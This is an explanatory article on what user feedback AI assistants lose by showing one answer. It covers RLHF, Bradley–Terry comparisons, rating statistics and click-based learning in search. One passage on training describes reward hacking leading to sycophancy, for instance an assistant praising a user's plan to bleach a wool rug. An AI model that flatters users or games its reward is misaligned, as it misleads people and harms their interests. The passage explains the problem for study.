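# What user feedback is lost when AI assistants give one answer instead of several options

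## The signals users give and how assistants learn from them

User feedback is anything the operator of an online service can learn from users about how well the service worked for them. Search engines, comparison sites and image generators show several options at once, so much of their feedback comes from which option users choose. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually show one answer, so their developers have to learn from occasional ratings, users' next messages, and behaviour such as copying the answer or leaving.

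### One question, two products

Suppose someone spills red wine on a wool rug and asks a search engine how to get it out. The results page has ten links. The person skips the first two, hovers over the third, opens the fourth, comes back after eight seconds, then opens a video further down and does not return.

The US antitrust case against Google showed that its search engine logs nearly all of this. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Judge Mehta (2025) described a Google system called Glue as essentially a "super query log". It records the query and its language, the user's location and device, what appeared on the page, and the user's clicks, hovers and time spent there, according to PPC Land's *Google ordered to share Glue data system in landmark antitrust ruling*. Mehta's other examples of such data, which Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025) reproduces, include whether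 the user clicks back from a page and how quickly. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* reports a Google affidavit stating that the log keeps every web result returned, in order, for thirteen months. Google therefore has a record of what the user passed over as well as what they picked. Rivals want this data, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) obliges Google to supply it to qualified competitors at least twice.

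Now the same person asks an assistant, which gives one answer: blot, use cold water and a little mild detergent, and don't rub. The person reads it and goes to clean the rug. The developer has a record of the prompt and the answer, with no further messages. Leaving without a click or a further message is called abandonment, and Aliannejadi, Gwizdka and Zamani (2024) point out in *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* that it can mean either that the user got what they came for or that they gave up hope of getting it.

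| | Results page with ten links | Assistant with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| What was on offer | Ten results and their order | One answer |
| Choice | Which links the person opened and which they skipped | None |
| Other behaviour | Hovers, time on the page, quick returns | Copying, sharing, clicks on cited sources |
| Signs of trouble | A return to the list, a new query | A rephrased question, a complaint in words |
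| Deliberate judgement | Feedback links under some results | Thumbs up or down, written comments |

Some results pages also show a single answer in a box above the ordinary links. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) lists the clicks a search engine can log around such a box: on the answer's source, to expand the answer, on other results, and on related queries. A user who reads the answer and does nothing else gives no input. But the box appears alongside alternatives, and a click on one of them is a hint that the answer fell short. An assistant's reply has no alternatives around it, apart from any sources it cites.

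Although assistants that give one answer lose clicks as feedback, a user can type "that's no good, the stain is a week old", which identifies the missing information better than any click could. Aliannejadi and colleagues consider such complaints especially valuable to designers, but found that the systems of 2024 mostly responded by apologising. *Future of Information Retrieval Research in the Age of Generative AI* (Allan, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of 44 experts who were unsure what counts as meaningful feedback without clicks on documents. They suggested substitutes including the absence of a follow-up question, requests such as "show me something different", and eye tracking.

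### Implicit and explicit feedback

Implicit feedback is behaviour that gives evidence of a user's preference but was meant for another purpose. The person who opened the video wanted to clean a rug, not to improve a search engine. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a heart reaction or a star rating.

Researchers use the terms "explicit" and "implicit" more loosely than this. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a paper on recommendation feeds, notes that "implicit" can mean a lack of intention, background attention or a lack of awareness. The purpose of a behaviour is easier to determine. By that test a "like" is explicit, although *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists liking, copying and sharing as implicit signals.

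Explicit feedback costs the user effort, but it can be negative as well as positive. Implicit feedback costs nothing extra, and researchers typically read it as positive only. Wang and colleagues show why with a small model of copying. Let P be 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not. Let A be 1 if this is an occasion on which the user would act on liking it, and 0 if not. Let C be 1 if the log shows a copy. Then

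C = P × A

The log records a signal only when a user is satisfied with the answer and has a reason to copy it. A satisfied user with no reason to copy anything looks the same in the log as a dissatisfied one.

A less obvious problem is that A varies with the kind of request. People copy good factual answers into documents but seldom copy a friendly conversation, even one they enjoyed. Suppose users like 50% of factual answers and copy 40% of those they like, so they copy 20% of all factual answers. Suppose they also like 80% of conversational replies but copy only 2% of those they like, which is 1.6% of the total. A developer who treated copying as liking would conclude that the factual answers were about twelve times as good, even though users liked them less often. Wang and colleagues propose a way to estimate P and A separately, but they tested it by simulating copies on top of existing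 datasets of explicit ratings, not on real logs, which are messier.

### Choices and ratings

An option set is the group of alternatives a user could see and choose from, such as the ten links about wine stains. A developer needs to know the option set to interpret a click as a preference. If the developer knows only that the user opened the video, the video might have been the only option. The developer also needs to know the order of the options, because people tend to look at and click what comes first regardless of its quality, which is called position bias.

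A pairwise comparison records which of two answers to the same prompt a person preferred. For example, someone might see one answer that recommends cold water and another that recommends salt, and pick the cold water. A single rating is a judgement of one answer shown without an alternative, such as a thumbs-up on the cold-water answer. The person who gave that thumbs-up might have preferred the salt answer if they had seen it.

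### From feedback to behaviour

A language model fresh from its initial training on a large body of text is, in the description given by *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), a document generator. Further training, called post-training, makes an assistant of it. At OpenAI this begins with examples: staff train the model on ideal responses written by people, according to the company's own account, which the developer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes. After that comes feedback, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training an assistant to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the usual sequence, which for the rug would go roughly like this:

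1. The model generates several answers to the same question about the stain, and people rank them. Where several people rank the same answers and disagree, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on these rankings. It takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts it until the answers people preferred tend to get the higher numbers, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts a difference between two scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other.
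3. The assistant then answers many more questions, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable.

The reward model in the second step is what lets a limited number of human judgements go a long way, since it can score answers that no person has ever read. The third step amounts to maximising

average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

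where β is a number the developer sets. Without the second term the assistant could drift into strange text that happens to score well. A developer would normally try the new version out before releasing it widely. OpenAI runs A/B tests, experiments that give different users different versions and compare the groups.

One variant, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the assistant directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model. The feedback can also take forms other than rankings. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to its post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which Willison was quoting. Providers disclose little, so it is hard to establish how much each one relies on each method.

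Training reinforces whatever behavior raises the scores, regardless of their source. If the reward model has flaws, the assistant can learn to exploit them instead of giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking. This can lead to sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, an assistant might praise a user's plan to bleach a wool rug, although bleach destroys wool. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has looked for sycophancy by checking for the opposite traits. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company lists these as a willingness to push back, to hold a position when challenged, to praise in proportion to merit and to speak frankly.

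### Answers shown and answers compared

A product that shows one answer may still have learned from comparisons between several. The number of answers a user sees is a decision about the interface. The developer separately decides how many answers to generate for each prompt during training, and the user never sees most of them. A person or an automated system then has to compare those answers, and the person need not be a user.

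In the procedure Coyne describes, annotators recruited by the developer compare the answers. Other developers use a model instead. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) drew its answers from 30 language models and had another model judge them, with no users involved. Constitutional AI, a method that one major provider uses, likewise takes feedback from an AI system. So an assistant that has never shown anyone two answers side by side may still have learned its behavior from a very large number of pairwise comparisons, but not from its own users' choices.

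How much that matters depends on what an annotator's comparison is evidence of. Coyne distinguishes several roles that annotators may have. In one, they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers are free to overrule them. A developer who checks annotators' work against reference answers supplied by its own staff treats them this way, so the resulting comparisons reflect the company's taste at least as much as the public's. An annotator also has no stained rug to try the advice on, while the user will know by evening whether it worked. But an annotator can have the time and expertise to check a claim that a hurried user would take on trust, and a user's choice may depend partly on which answer came first.

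Assistants sometimes show users more than one answer. In its A/B tests, OpenAI tracks "preferences in side by side comparisons" along with thumbs ratings and patterns of use.

### Three claims about single answers

The broadest claim is that developers learn less about what users prefer when an assistant shows only one answer. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this case in *NExT-Search* for AI search, in which a system retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them. In ordinary web search, better results attract more users, whose clicks then improve the results. Dai and colleagues argue that AI search breaks this loop for a reason that goes beyond the lack of choice. The system splits the question into parts, retrieves passages and composes the answer, and a thumbs-down on the final text doesn't show which stage went wrong, whereas a click on a search result is at least tied to one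 document. Theirs is a perspective paper and doesn't measure the effect.

There is some reason to doubt the claim. Mehta found that Google considered using its click data in the initial training of its Gemini models but decided that the benefit did not justify the cost. He also found that the Gemini app had no distinct advantage over rival chatbots on factuality and other technical benchmarks, despite Google's enormous store of clicks. This is weak evidence about preferences, since there was little sign that Google had used the clicks to train Gemini. The claim depends on whether annotators' comparisons and users' typed replies can replace the information that the missing choices would have supplied.

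A narrower claim is that single answers favour sycophancy because a person who sees only a flattering answer has no franker one to compare it with and so gives it a thumbs-up. Showing that ratings reward flattery would not establish this, since people might well pick the flattering answer from a pair too. In that case the problem would be learning from approval in general, and a second answer would not fix it. Testing the claim requires comparing how often people reward flattery in each format, with the same people and the same kinds of question.

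The remaining claim is that showing one answer makes developers depend on explicit ratings. Dai and colleagues describe the feedback available to AI search as typically limited to likes, dislikes and brief comments. If so, the response rate, the share of answers on which users leave feedback, becomes critical. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) starts from the observation that users rarely give explicit feedback, and uses mouse movements and gaze instead. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on what users write in ordinary conversations. If such signals prove good enough to train on, developers depend on explicit ratings out of habit and could stop. Their dependence on users' ratings would also need to be distinguished from their dependence on paid annotators, whose comparisons are just as explicit but who didn't ask the questions themselves.

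## How much a choice between two answers reveals, compared with a rating of one

Suppose 10,000 people ask an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool rug, and the developer has two possible answers. Answer A recommends cold water with a little detergent, and answer B recommends salt. The developer could show everyone both answers and ask which is better, or show each person one answer, chosen by coin flip, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The people and the answers are the same either way, so any difference in what the developer learns comes from the format.

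### Why users' standards drop out of a comparison

The usual model for the first format is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the answers' scores are s_A and s_B, then

P(A preferred) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives 55%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

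A thumbs-up also depends on how good an answer has to be before a particular user approves of it. If c_u is that user's threshold, then

P(thumbs-up) = σ(s − c_u)

Say A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. A lenient user with a threshold of −1 gives B a thumbs-up 82% of the time. A strict user with a threshold of 2 gives A a thumbs-up only 27% of the time. If the lenient user happens to see B and the strict user happens to see A, the worse answer will probably get the better rating. If they each see both answers, each prefers A with the same probability, 62%, because the threshold cancels:

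(s_A − c_u) − (s_B − c_u) = s_A − s_B

The threshold also cancels if one person rates both answers separately and likes only one of them, and the probability that the liked answer is A is again σ(s_A − s_B). Yang and Ma (2024), in *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model*, use this to turn ratings into comparisons, by pairing ratings that the same person gave to different items. They point out that someone who rates only one item contributes nothing to the estimate. Search engines use the same principle in interleaving, which merges two rankings into a single list for one user to judge.

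In the rug example, the coin flip partly makes up for having only single ratings. With enough people, it spreads the lenient and the strict about evenly between A and B, so the developer can compare the two shares of thumbs-up. The differences in people's thresholds still add noise. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) models this noise with a normal curve instead of the logistic one. In that model, thresholds with a standard deviation of 1 shrink the apparent gap between A and B to 71% of its true size, so the developer needs about twice as many ratings to detect it.

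Thresholds are a bigger problem when there are many answers to rank. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies an idealised case in which everyone agrees on the order of n items and nobody makes mistakes, but each user approves only of items above a personal threshold. Two items get different ratings only from users whose thresholds fall between them, and the platform doesn't know in advance who those users are. A nearly perfect ranking takes on the order of n² users, compared with about n log n comparisons. For 100 answers, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 users against several hundred comparisons. Developers rarely need a perfect ranking, though, and the paper also shows that a number of users proportional to n is enough to place each item within a roughly constant distance of its true rank.

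### The precision of each format

Suppose two answers are almost equally good and all users have the same threshold, which is the most favourable case for ratings. A yes-or-no response with probability p of "yes" carries p(1 − p) units of statistical information about the score gap behind it, with a maximum of 1/4 when p is 1/2. The variance of an estimate is roughly 1 divided by the total information.

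Let n be the number of prompts and a the share of comparisons that users answer. The developer gets an comparisons (a times n), each worth 1/4, so the estimate of s_A − s_B has a variance of

4 / (an)

Now let q be the share of single answers that users rate, with about half the ratings positive. There are qn ratings, but only qn/2 of them are about A, so the estimate of A's score relative to the threshold has a variance of 8/(qn). The same goes for B. The developer has to subtract one estimate from the other, and their variances add up:

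16 / (qn)

The variance from ratings is therefore 4a/q times the variance from comparisons. The following results for the rug example assume response rates of 50% for comparisons and 1% for ratings.

| | Both answers shown | One answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Assumed response rate | 50% | 1% |
| Responses | 5,000 | 100 |
| Variance of the estimated gap | 0.0008 | 0.16 |
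| Standard error | about 0.028 | 0.4 |

If the true gap is 0.2, the developer could easily detect it from the comparisons, where it is seven standard errors. In the ratings it is half a standard error, which the developer could not distinguish from chance. To measure the gap as precisely with ratings, the developer would need them from two million prompts.

Most of this 200-fold difference comes from the response rates, which account for a factor of 50. The format accounts for the remaining factor of four, so 25 answered comparisons reveal about as much as 100 ratings. An assistant that persuaded half its users to rate single answers would close most of the gap. If users ignored comparisons as often as they ignore thumbs buttons, showing two answers would help only a little.

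Some of the assumptions overstate how much ratings reveal. If 90% of ratings are positive, each carries less information, and the standard error in the example rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. The derivation also assumes that the same scores determine both ratings and choices, but in practice people's ratings and choices sometimes disagree. Goldberger and Rudi cite evidence that one set of scores can fit both kinds of data if the model allows a different amount of noise in each.

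Comparisons also take more effort, because the developer has to generate a second answer and the user has to read it. By the arithmetic above, a comparison stops being worthwhile once it takes more than four times the effort of a rating, assuming people would be equally willing to do either. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that with long texts or videos, most of the effort goes into reading or watching them. Someone who has already read an answer can rate it with almost no extra effort.

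Fageot and colleagues simulated dividing a fixed amount of effort between rating and comparing 100 items. When a rating and a comparison took equal effort and the simulation picked items at random, the split made little difference, though comparisons did slightly better. They then made each comparison take eight times as much effort as a rating, used the ratings to decide which items to compare, and gave more weight to scoring the best items correctly. In one such setting, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 for either method alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Putting as little as a tenth of the effort into the less-used method was enough. The data were synthetic, and they had looked for a setting that would favour a mixture, but the result makes intuitive sense because ratings separate good items from bad ones with little effort, and comparisons then separate the good ones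 from each other. Goldberger and Rudi also recommend rating first and then comparing.

### Ratings that never arrive

The variance formulas treat the 1% of users who leave ratings as a random sample, which they probably aren't. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) had users of an online radio service rate randomly selected songs. These ratings differed markedly from the ratings of songs that users had selected themselves. Many users also reported that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. In *Learning From Missing Data Using Selection Bias in Movie Recommendation*, Vernade and Cappé (2015) found that people were more likely to select the films that they rated highly. Although users of an assistant don't select their answers in this way, they still decide whether to rate them.

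Suppose 60% of users like answer A and 70% like answer B. Of the people who see A, 1% rate it, whether or not they like it. B contains an irritating mistake, and 3% of the people who dislike it leave a rating, compared with 1% of those who like it. Of every 1,000 people who see B, about seven leave a thumbs-up and nine leave a thumbs-down. B's approval therefore appears to be 44%, compared with 60% for A, although more people liked B. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would only make the developer more certain of the wrong conclusion that more people like A.

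It helps to write this in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of likes to dislikes. If r₊ is the rate at which pleased users leave ratings and r₋ the rate for displeased users, then

observed log-odds = true log-odds + log(r₊ / r₋)

If displeasure makes users more likely to leave a rating by the same amount for every answer, it adds the same term to the scores for A and B. That term cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The comparison can be skewed when some answers provoke more ratings than others. The people who rate may also have different tastes from those who don't, in which case the developer learns what the raters like.

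Comparisons can be biased in the same ways as ratings, since users can skip them. If half of users answer and 55% of those prefer A, the share of all users who prefer A could in principle be anywhere from 27.5% to 77.5%. If only 1% answer, with the same split, the range is from under 1% to over 99%. A high response rate makes the estimate more precise and also limits how far skipped comparisons can bias it.

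### Answers that nobody sees

So far, the developer has flipped a coin to decide whether to show A or B. If it always showed A, it could collect a million ratings without learning how users would rate B. A developer that gets feedback only on the answer shown has to vary its answers to learn about the alternatives.

When different users are shown different answers, some get the worse one, so a cautious developer might show B, the new answer, to only 5% of users. With 100 ratings in total, about five would then be about B, and the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.4 to about 0.92. A comparison avoids this trade-off because everyone who sees the new answer also sees the old one.

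The developer doesn't need to test every pair of answers to every question, since a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a small test in which a reward model trained on thumbs ratings from separate conversations could still rank alternative answers to the same prompt. But the rankings could be wrong if the assistant gives different kinds of answer in different kinds of conversation. For example, if the assistant recommends detergent only for small stains and salt only for large ones, the reward model may wrongly score salt lower because large stains are harder to remove.

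### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose A recommended bleach and B recommended scrubbing with boiling water, both of which ruin wool rugs. Users might still prefer A by a wide margin, and the developer would have no sign that both answers were bad. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so the developer can't learn from comparisons whether the answers are good. The developer could learn this from ratings, because both answers would get mostly thumbs-downs, at least from people who had tried them.

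How much the general quality of the answers matters depends on what the developer wants to do. Goldberger and Rudi call information about average quality irrelevant to picking the best few items, since it doesn't affect their order. Similarly, adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answers RLHF favours. But general quality does matter if the developer is deciding whether the assistant should answer a type of question at all, or which subjects need work.

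Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is. If everybody slightly prefers A, it wins every time, just as it would if B were dangerous. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that this is a fundamental limitation, and reports that models trained on how strongly people preferred an answer got better ratings and higher benchmark scores. But a thumbs-up doesn't record strength either, so this is a reason to collect more detail in both kinds of feedback.

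### When people score better than they compare

All this assumes that people are equally careful in both formats. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, who either gave numbers or chose the larger of two. The tasks included estimating the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities, counting spelling mistakes, and judging advertising taglines and search results.

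Shah and colleagues found that people made fewer errors when they compared two items directly than when they gave each item a number and the numbers were converted into a comparison. This held in all seven experiments, although in theory two numbers should be at least as informative as a comparison. The difference was largest for distances between cities, where 46% of the converted comparisons were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. For taglines, which had no correct answer, "error" meant disagreement between participants, and the rates were 31% for converted comparisons and 29% for direct ones. Comparing was also faster than giving numbers in every experiment. This suggests that people don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads.

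A number from 0 to 100 can carry more information than a choice between two answers, so lower error per response doesn't guarantee better estimates. Shah and colleagues therefore used the responses of five participants at a time to estimate the true values in three of the experiments. Comparisons gave more accurate values for distances and for the pitch of sounds. For spelling mistakes, they were nearly as accurate as scoring, with an average squared error of 0.358 against 0.350. Comparisons also gave the better ordering in all three experiments.

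Shah and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that comparing is better than scoring when the noise in comparisons is low enough relative to the noise in scores. The later *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) confirms that the cutoff depends on the noise levels and the range of the scores, not on the number of items or responses. Their bounds are too loose to locate the cutoff exactly. They recommend trying both methods on a few questions with known answers.

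A thumbs-up reveals even less than the scores in these experiments because it is only a yes or no. But many of the experiments used items that were easier to compare at a glance than two long answers from an assistant. Not everyone accepts that comparisons are better. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* is a 2018 paper on whether one score from each reviewer can still beat random guessing when reviewers' scales may be distorted in any way. Fageot and colleagues cite it as the only work they know of that argues in favour of ratings.

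### All feedback as a choice

The threshold c_u has so far been just a number. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer an interpretation of it. They were writing about robots that learn what people want, and they treat every kind of feedback as a choice from an option set, even if nobody presented the options. A learner first has to work out what else the person could have done. It then has to translate each option into something that the robot does, because the person cares about the robot's behaviour. The probability that the person chooses option c is

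P(c) = e^(β × r(c)) / (sum of e^(β × r(c′)) over every option c′)

where r(c) is the value to the person of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. With two answers on the screen and β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

Feedback can be treated as a choice even when the options are hidden. Someone who switches off a robot could have left it alone, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than whatever it was about to do. For reward and punishment, Jeon and colleagues draw on studies showing that people judge a robot relative to their expectations. They treat a reward as a choice of what the robot did over what the person expected, and a punishment as the opposite choice. The chance of a reward then has the same form as σ(s − c_u), where s is the value of what the robot did and the threshold c_u is the value of what the person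 expected. A thumbs-up in effect compares an answer with the one the user expected, so if users come to expect more, the same answer will get fewer thumbs-ups.

The kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also informative. In a simulation, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. Robots that took this choice into account learned more than robots that considered only the feedback itself. The advantage disappeared when the person chose the type of feedback at random.

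Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about which options a person chose from when it cannot see them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study the effects of this error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices. A similar error could occur with two answers side by side if the user picks the first without reading the second.

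Freedman and colleagues simulated small grid worlds in which a robot had to infer from a demonstrated route how a person felt about lava and long journeys. They tested several kinds of mistake about which routes the person could have chosen. Most did little harm, and some cancelled out on average. The worst results came when the person had only bad options and the robot was wrong about which ones. In one case, the person had two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set of options left out the rejected route and included shorter routes with less lava that weren't available, so it inferred that the person wanted a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. The researchers suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few.

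### What silence means after a single answer

When a person reads one answer about the rug and leaves, a developer who wants to learn from this has to decide what else the person might have done, such as pressing thumbs-down, complaining, or rephrasing the question. Leaving suggests that the answer was good enough if the person considered all of these options, but it suggests very little if they never noticed the buttons and had no time for a second attempt.

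Suppose that 70% of all users are satisfied. The table shows how the meaning of silence changes with assumptions about who stays silent.

| Satisfied users who leave silently | Dissatisfied users who leave silently | Chance that a silent user was satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 92% |
| 95% | 80% | 73% |
| 60% | 80% | 64% |

In the first row, unhappy users usually speak up, so silence is good evidence of success. In the second, they seldom do, so the developer learns almost nothing new from silence. In the third, satisfied users often stay to ask something else while dissatisfied ones give up, so silence is a sign of failure. Much like the robot that learned to prefer lava, an assistant would learn the wrong lesson if its developer assumed the first row when the third was true.

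Freedman and colleagues' advice to assume a large option set doesn't obviously help either. The more alternatives the developer assumes the user rejected, the more the user's silence looks like approval, which is the mistake in the peanut example.

Jeon and colleagues' approach also shows why a rephrased question is easier to interpret than a missing rating. A thumbs-down usually does nothing to improve the current answer, so users have little reason to press it even when the answer is bad. Rephrasing might produce a better answer, so someone who rephrases presumably thinks another attempt is worth the effort.

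## Learning from clicks on ranked search results

Much of this guesswork disappears when a search engine shows ten links. Someone who opens the third link about wine stains has probably seen the two above it, so the click also suggests which links they turned down. The search engine can therefore turn ordinary clicks into pairwise comparisons without asking users to compare links.

### From a click to a preference

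A click on a search result doesn't necessarily mean that the user approves of the page. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) gives evidence of this from LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. LASER tried three ranking methods, and people who judged the results found substantial differences in quality. Yet the average position of the links that users clicked was almost the same for all three, at 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04. Users seem to have looked through the first ten or so links and opened the most promising ones, however good or bad the list was.

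Joachims instead treats a click as a choice among the results that the user saw. His rule assumes that the user prefers a clicked result to every skipped result above it, so a search engine learns only from users who disagree with its ranking. If someone skips results 1 and 2 and clicks result 3, the engine records a preference for 3 over 1 and for 3 over 2. It records nothing about 1 against 2, since the user rejected both, or about result 4, which the user may never have looked at. In Joachims's example, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks results 1, 3 and 7. This gives five preferences: 3 over 2, and 7 over 2, 4, 5 and 6. The click on result 1 gives none because there was nothing above it to skip.

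To see how a preference changes the ranking, suppose a search engine scores pages on two features. One is how well the page's words match the query, and the other is how many sites link to it. Result 1 has 0.5 for word match and 0.8 for links, and result 3 has 0.9 and 0.3. If both features have a weight of 1, result 1 scores 1.3 and result 3 scores 1.2. For "3 over 1" to hold, the weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy

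0.9w₁ + 0.3w₂ > 0.5w₁ + 0.8w₂

which is true when w₁ is more than 1.25 times w₂. The search engine therefore learns to give word match more weight, and that also changes the ranking for queries on which nobody has clicked yet.

Real logs contain contradictory preferences because people differ and some clicks are careless. Joachims's algorithm, the Ranking SVM, looks for weights that violate as few of the preferences as possible. He tested it on a search engine that combined results from other search engines. After training on a couple of hundred examples, it ranked results for one group of users better than Google did in 2002.

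### What people look at before they click

The rule depends on people having seen the results they skipped. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, checked this by tracking Cornell University students' eyes while they used Google. Everyone got the same ten tasks, such as finding the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician or the location of New York's tallest mountain. The first round had 34 participants and produced usable eye data for 29. The second had 22, with usable data for 16. In the second round, one group saw Google's top two results swapped and another saw the whole page in reverse order, while the others saw the normal results. No participant suspected that the results had been changed.

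Participants mostly read from the top down. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the first 74% of the time and the second 83%, but the fourth only 48%. These figures are probably a little low because the eye tracker missed some glances. In about 4% of these cases, it recorded no look at the third result, even though the participant clicked it.

Separate judges, who didn't know Google's order, then ranked the results for each query by how promising their titles and snippets looked. The table shows how often different ways of interpreting clicks agreed with the judges. The figures for Google's order come from the first round, and those for the reversed order come from the second.

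| Preference inferred from the click | Agreement, Google's order | Agreement, reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked result beats skipped results above it | 81% | 83% |
| Last clicked result beats skipped results above it | 83% | 85% |
| Clicked result beats an unclicked result just below it | 84% | 70% |
| Later click beats earlier click | 67% | 29% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the judges agreed with one another 89.5% of the time in the first round and 82.5% in the second. Joachims's rule came fairly close to what the researchers could have got by asking people directly, and it worked about as well when the ranking was reversed. The rule in the third row scores slightly higher on Google's own order, but much of that advantage comes from Google usually having put the better result higher already. A person who always clicked the first link would have agreed with the judges 62% of the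 time.

Joachims and colleagues also found that people favour the top result for reasons other than its quality. Participants looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The researchers then swapped the top two results. When judges preferred the second of the swapped results, participants still opened only the first on ten results pages and only the second on seven. When judges preferred the first, participants opened only the first on 15 pages and only the second on one. The researchers attributed this to users trusting Google to put the best result on top. These are small numbers from students doing set tasks, though the pattern was the same when the results were in Google's original order.

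Searches without a click were also informative. About 40% of the queries in the second round got no clicks. If the participant then rephrased the query and clicked a result, the researchers inferred that this result was better than the top two results of the earlier query. These inferences matched the judges' assessments 84% of the time. The method works because the search engine records both the results a person rejected and the one they accepted afterwards.

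### Quick returns and attractive titles

In the wine example, the person opened the fourth link, came back after eight seconds and then opened a video further down. Under Joachims's rule, the click on the fourth link counts as a preference for it over the first three. But eight seconds is hardly enough time to learn how to clean a rug, so the person probably came back because the page didn't help.

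Dwell time is the time between opening a result and returning to the list. A search engine can use it to discount clicks that ended in a quick return, or to infer that the user preferred the page they opened next. Joachims and colleagues didn't test dwell time, but they had judges rate both the pages and their titles and snippets. In the second round, the clicked-beats-skipped rule agreed with 83% of the judgements of titles and snippets but only 78% of the judgements of pages. The rule that a later click beats an earlier one agreed with 47% of the judgements of titles and snippets and 64% of the judgements of pages, although both figures have wide margins of error. One would expect this pattern if people sometimes open a bad page because its title is good, then go back and choose again.

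Dwell time, the time a person spends on a page, is hard to interpret. In their review of earlier work, Joachims and colleagues report that Morita and Shinoda found in 1994 that people spent longer on news stories that interested them. Kelly and Belkin found in 2004 that reading time did not indicate whether a document was relevant to a search, because it varied so much between people and tasks. A person checking whether bleach harms wool might find the answer in four seconds and leave satisfied, while someone else might spend five minutes on a confusing page. Fox and colleagues had more success in 2005 by combining reading time with other signs, such as how the user left the page.

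Even a good combination of these signals records only what happened during the search. Many people may click on a page titled "Remove any wine stain in ten seconds" and read all of it, including its advice to use bleach. They will find out that the advice was wrong when they try it on the rug, but the search engine will probably have no record of that.

### Correcting for position

Joachims's rule deals with position bias by throwing away most of the data. The usual alternative is to keep every click and weight it according to how likely people were to see the result. The simplest version assumes that

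P(click) = P(the user examines that rank) × P(the user clicks after examining it)

To estimate how many clicks a result would get if every user examined it, the search engine divides its clicks by the probability that users examine it. Suppose users examine the first result 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time. A click on the first result then counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.11 clicks, and a click on the fifth counts as 1/0.3, or about 3.33.

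| | Page at rank 1 | Page at rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Users who examine it | 900 | 300 |
| Clicks | 360 | 180 |
| Weight of each click | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Weighted clicks | 400 | 600 |

The first page looks twice as good as the fifth by raw click count. After the correction, the fifth page looks better, because 60% of the people who looked at it clicked it, compared with 40% for the first page.

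The correction makes the estimate noisier, because each click on a low-ranked page counts as several. In this example, the standard error is about 17 weighted clicks for the page at rank 1 and 40 for the page at rank 5. If only one user in a thousand examined a page, a single accidental click would count as 1,000. Search engines can reduce this noise by capping the weights, but that leaves some of the bias in the estimate.

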